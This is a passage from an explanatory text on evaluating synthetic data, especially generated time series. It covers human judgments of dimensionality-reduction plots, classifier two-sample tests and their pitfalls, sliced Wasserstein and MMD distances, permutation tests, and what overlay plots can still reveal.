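Lewis, van der Maaten and de Sa (2012), in *A Behavioral Investigation of Dimensionality Reduction*, asked novices and experts to judge plots of the same data made with different methods. The experts were reasonably consistent with one another, while the novices generally disagreed about which plots were good. This is a reason not to show rival plots side by side and let readers outside the field decide. The experts' agreement does not prove that they were right, because people with the same training can share the same habits.

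In *DumbleDR*, Morariu, Bibal and colleagues (2021) asked people to pick "good" and "misleading" plots from sets of scatter plots of image collections, and used several quality scores to predict their choices. The resulting model of people's preferences could save an analyst from looking through hundreds of plots. But it has the same problem as metrics trained on human ratings. If people like clean gaps between clusters, the model will learn to recommend plots that show them, whether or not the gaps exist in the data.

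Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured performance as well as preference in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*. They compared 12 reduction methods in four controlled experiments, in which people had to identify clusters, decide which cluster a point belonged to, compare distances between clusters, and compare their densities. UMAP and t-SNE were best for the first two tasks. Linear methods were better than nonlinear ones for comparing densities.

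The density result is the most relevant one for overlay plots. Someone checking whether a generative model has the right proportions must judge whether each region is as dense in blue as in red. t-SNE and UMAP even out density, so they are poorly suited to this, although people find them the most helpful for seeing clusters.

In *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections*, Doh and colleagues (2025) found that practitioners choosing a plot for analysis favoured eye-catching plots over ones that represented the data faithfully. The bias was stronger when colours marked the classes and when people had less time to look. Both conditions are common in practice, since overlay plots always use colour and a reader of a paper may glance at a row of small panels for only a few seconds.

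### Replacing the viewer with a classifier

A classifier can make the same comparison using every dimension. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) set out the statistics in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. The procedure resembles a real-or-fake test with a program as the rater:

1. Take equal numbers of real and generated items and label them by source.
2. Split them at random into a training set and a test set.
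3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the *n* items of the test set.
5. Compare this accuracy with what guessing would produce.

If the two distributions are identical, no classifier can do better than guess, and the number of correct answers behaves like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a coin. The accuracy then averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), so the test statistic is

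*z* = 2√*n* (accuracy − 0.5).

With 1,000 test items and 550 correct answers, *z* is about 3.2. Guessing would produce a score that high less than once in a thousand tries, so the researcher can conclude that the distributions differ.

The accuracy also indicates how much the two distributions differ. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of ½(1 + *V*), where *V* is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of items. No classifier can beat this in the long run, so an accuracy of 55% implies that *V* is at least about 0.1, apart from sampling error.

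In the example of the patients with three readings, the difference between real and generated patients lay in the third principal component, so a plot of the first two hid it. A classifier that labelled every patient between −0.5 and 0.5 on the third component "generated" and everyone else "real" would correctly label about 38% of generated patients and 99% of real ones. Its overall accuracy would be about 69%, far above chance.

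### When the classifier is wrong

A classifier may fail to tell real data from generated data because the two are alike or because it cannot detect how they differ. Logistic regression, a simple and popular method, separates two groups with a single flat boundary. In the patient example, the real and generated patients have the same averages, so with enough data logistic regression would give every reading a weight of zero. Its accuracy would be 50%, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the generative model was perfect.

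TimeGAN's software uses a very small neural network for this test. In *TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild*, the network has half as many memory units as the data have variables, rounded down. For share data with six variables, three units must summarise all 24 time steps. Esteve and Zanin used a much larger network, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores from the TimeGAN software.

Results can also change from one training run to the next. Li and colleagues repeated the test five times and reported how far the accuracy was from 50%. For their own model on share prices, the average distance was 5.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 8.7. The distance in at least one run must have been far larger than in the others. A researcher who ran the test once might have reported near-perfect data or an obvious fault, depending on the run.

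A small test set can hide even a difference that the classifier has learned to recognise. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 52%. With 400 test items, it needs to score about 54.1% to pass the usual 5% significance threshold, which it would do only about one time in five. Detecting the difference four times out of five would take nearly 3,900 test items, and many medical datasets are smaller than that.

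Overlapping windows create the opposite problem. The share data in *TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild* yield 3,661 windows, but the record is long enough for only about 153 without overlap. After shuffling, a test window may share 23 of its 24 steps with a training window. The coin-toss formula assumes independent items, so it will overstate the evidence. Testing on a later stretch of the record would remove much of this overlap.

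A classifier can also tell generated data from real data by an unimportant difference. If a hospital records heart rates as whole numbers and a model generates values like 71.83, the classifier could recognise every generated patient from the decimals. The model has made a mistake, but rounding would fix it, and the classifier's 100% accuracy would not be evidence about whether the patients are medically plausible. The researcher has to find out which features the classifier used.

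A classifier test can also miss memorisation. If a model returns training series at random, its output has the same distribution as those series, and the classifier may find no difference. Accuracy well below 50% can be a warning, because the classifier may be labelling generated test items as real after seeing the originals in training. TimeGAN's score loses this information because it treats 40% and 60% accuracy as equally far from chance. Esteve and Zanin's search for the most similar real day is a more direct check for memorisation.

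### Two distances without a classifier

The sliced Wasserstein distance compares the sets along many lines. In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance between two equally large sets is easy to calculate. The program sorts both sets, pairs their values in order, and averages the absolute differences. For the values 1, 3 and 8 and the values 2, 5 and 7, the differences are 1, 2 and 1, so the distance is 4/3. With more dimensions, the program projects all the items onto lines in many random directions, calculates this distance along each line, and averages the results.

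Unlike a PCA plot, the method does not favour the directions in which the real data vary most. But a random line may capture very little of a difference confined to one direction. In 1,000 dimensions, a shift along one axis typically shrinks to about 3% of its size when projected onto a random line. Random variation between samples can easily hide such a small shift.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the calculation behind KID and CMMD, compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets. A common choice for the similarity of two items is exp(−*d*²/(2*h*²)), where *d* is the distance between them and *h* is a width the user chooses. With this choice, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, but a bad width can make MMD useless in practice. If *h* is much smaller than the typical distance, nearly all similarities are close to 0,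 and if it is much larger, they are all close to 1. Either way, the averages within and between the sets are almost equal, even if the sets are very different. Li and colleagues combined several widths to reduce this risk.

Neither distance has a fixed value that counts as a match, because two batches of real data also differ a little. Researchers usually use a permutation test instead. A program pools the items, reassigns the labels "real" and "generated" at random, recalculates the distance, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The test can still miss a difference if there are too few items or the width or directions are poorly chosen.

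### Testing the tests

Bischoff and colleagues compared several of these methods in their guide to statistical distances and found that they could give different results on similar data. A researcher who tries five methods and reports only the most favourable result does little better than one who picks the best-looking plot.

*STEB* (2025), a benchmark for evaluating synthetic time series, compares 41 measures from the literature. It applies 13 kinds of controlled change to ten datasets and checks whether each measure responds reliably and gives consistent scores. Heusel and colleagues used the same principle to test FID on damaged faces, but *STEB* tests many more measures. It ranks them and confirms that scores depend heavily on the method used to convert each series into a feature vector.

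This dependence matters for plots too, because averaging across variables also converts a series into a shorter list. But the benchmark excluded plots, which give no score unless a person or another program judges them. Its ranking therefore cannot show whether a t-SNE plot would have done better or worse than any of the 41 measures. To find out, someone would have to show people plots of data with known faults and count how many of the faults they noticed.

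### What an overlay plot is still good for

Someone looking at a plot may notice a problem that nobody thought to test for. If a hospital's system records missing readings as −999, the affected patients may form a separate cluster. A group of generated series may stand apart because a program did not convert them back to the original units. A tight clump of points could be hundreds of copies of one series.

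Gupta and colleagues made such a discovery from their plot of household solar power. The generated series formed an isolated cluster around a few real ones, and the researchers traced this to a setting that made the random part of the series too variable. The fault was worth fixing, but they needed forecasts to see how much it mattered, and the results were mixed. Training on the generated series instead of real data from a related dataset raised the error by 4% for one forecasting model and 24% for another, and lowered it by 4% for a third.

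Some plots compare real and generated data without reducing their dimension. Arnout, Kehrer and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Evaluation of Generative Adversarial Networks for Time Series Data*, calculate the distance from each generated series to the nearest real one, and from each real series to the nearest generated one. They show these distances as heatmaps over the course of training, and use PCA only to sort the series so that similar ones are next to each other.

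An expert used the heatmaps to examine two GANs trained on short electrocardiogram segments. The first model's series came to resemble real ones, but real series at both ends of the sorted order had no close match among the generated series. The expert concluded that the model had collapsed to one type of heartbeat. The second model generated close matches for almost all the real series. This was a single demonstration, not a controlled experiment. However, the colours showed distances between complete series, so overlapping points could not hide the missing heartbeats as they could in a scatter plot.
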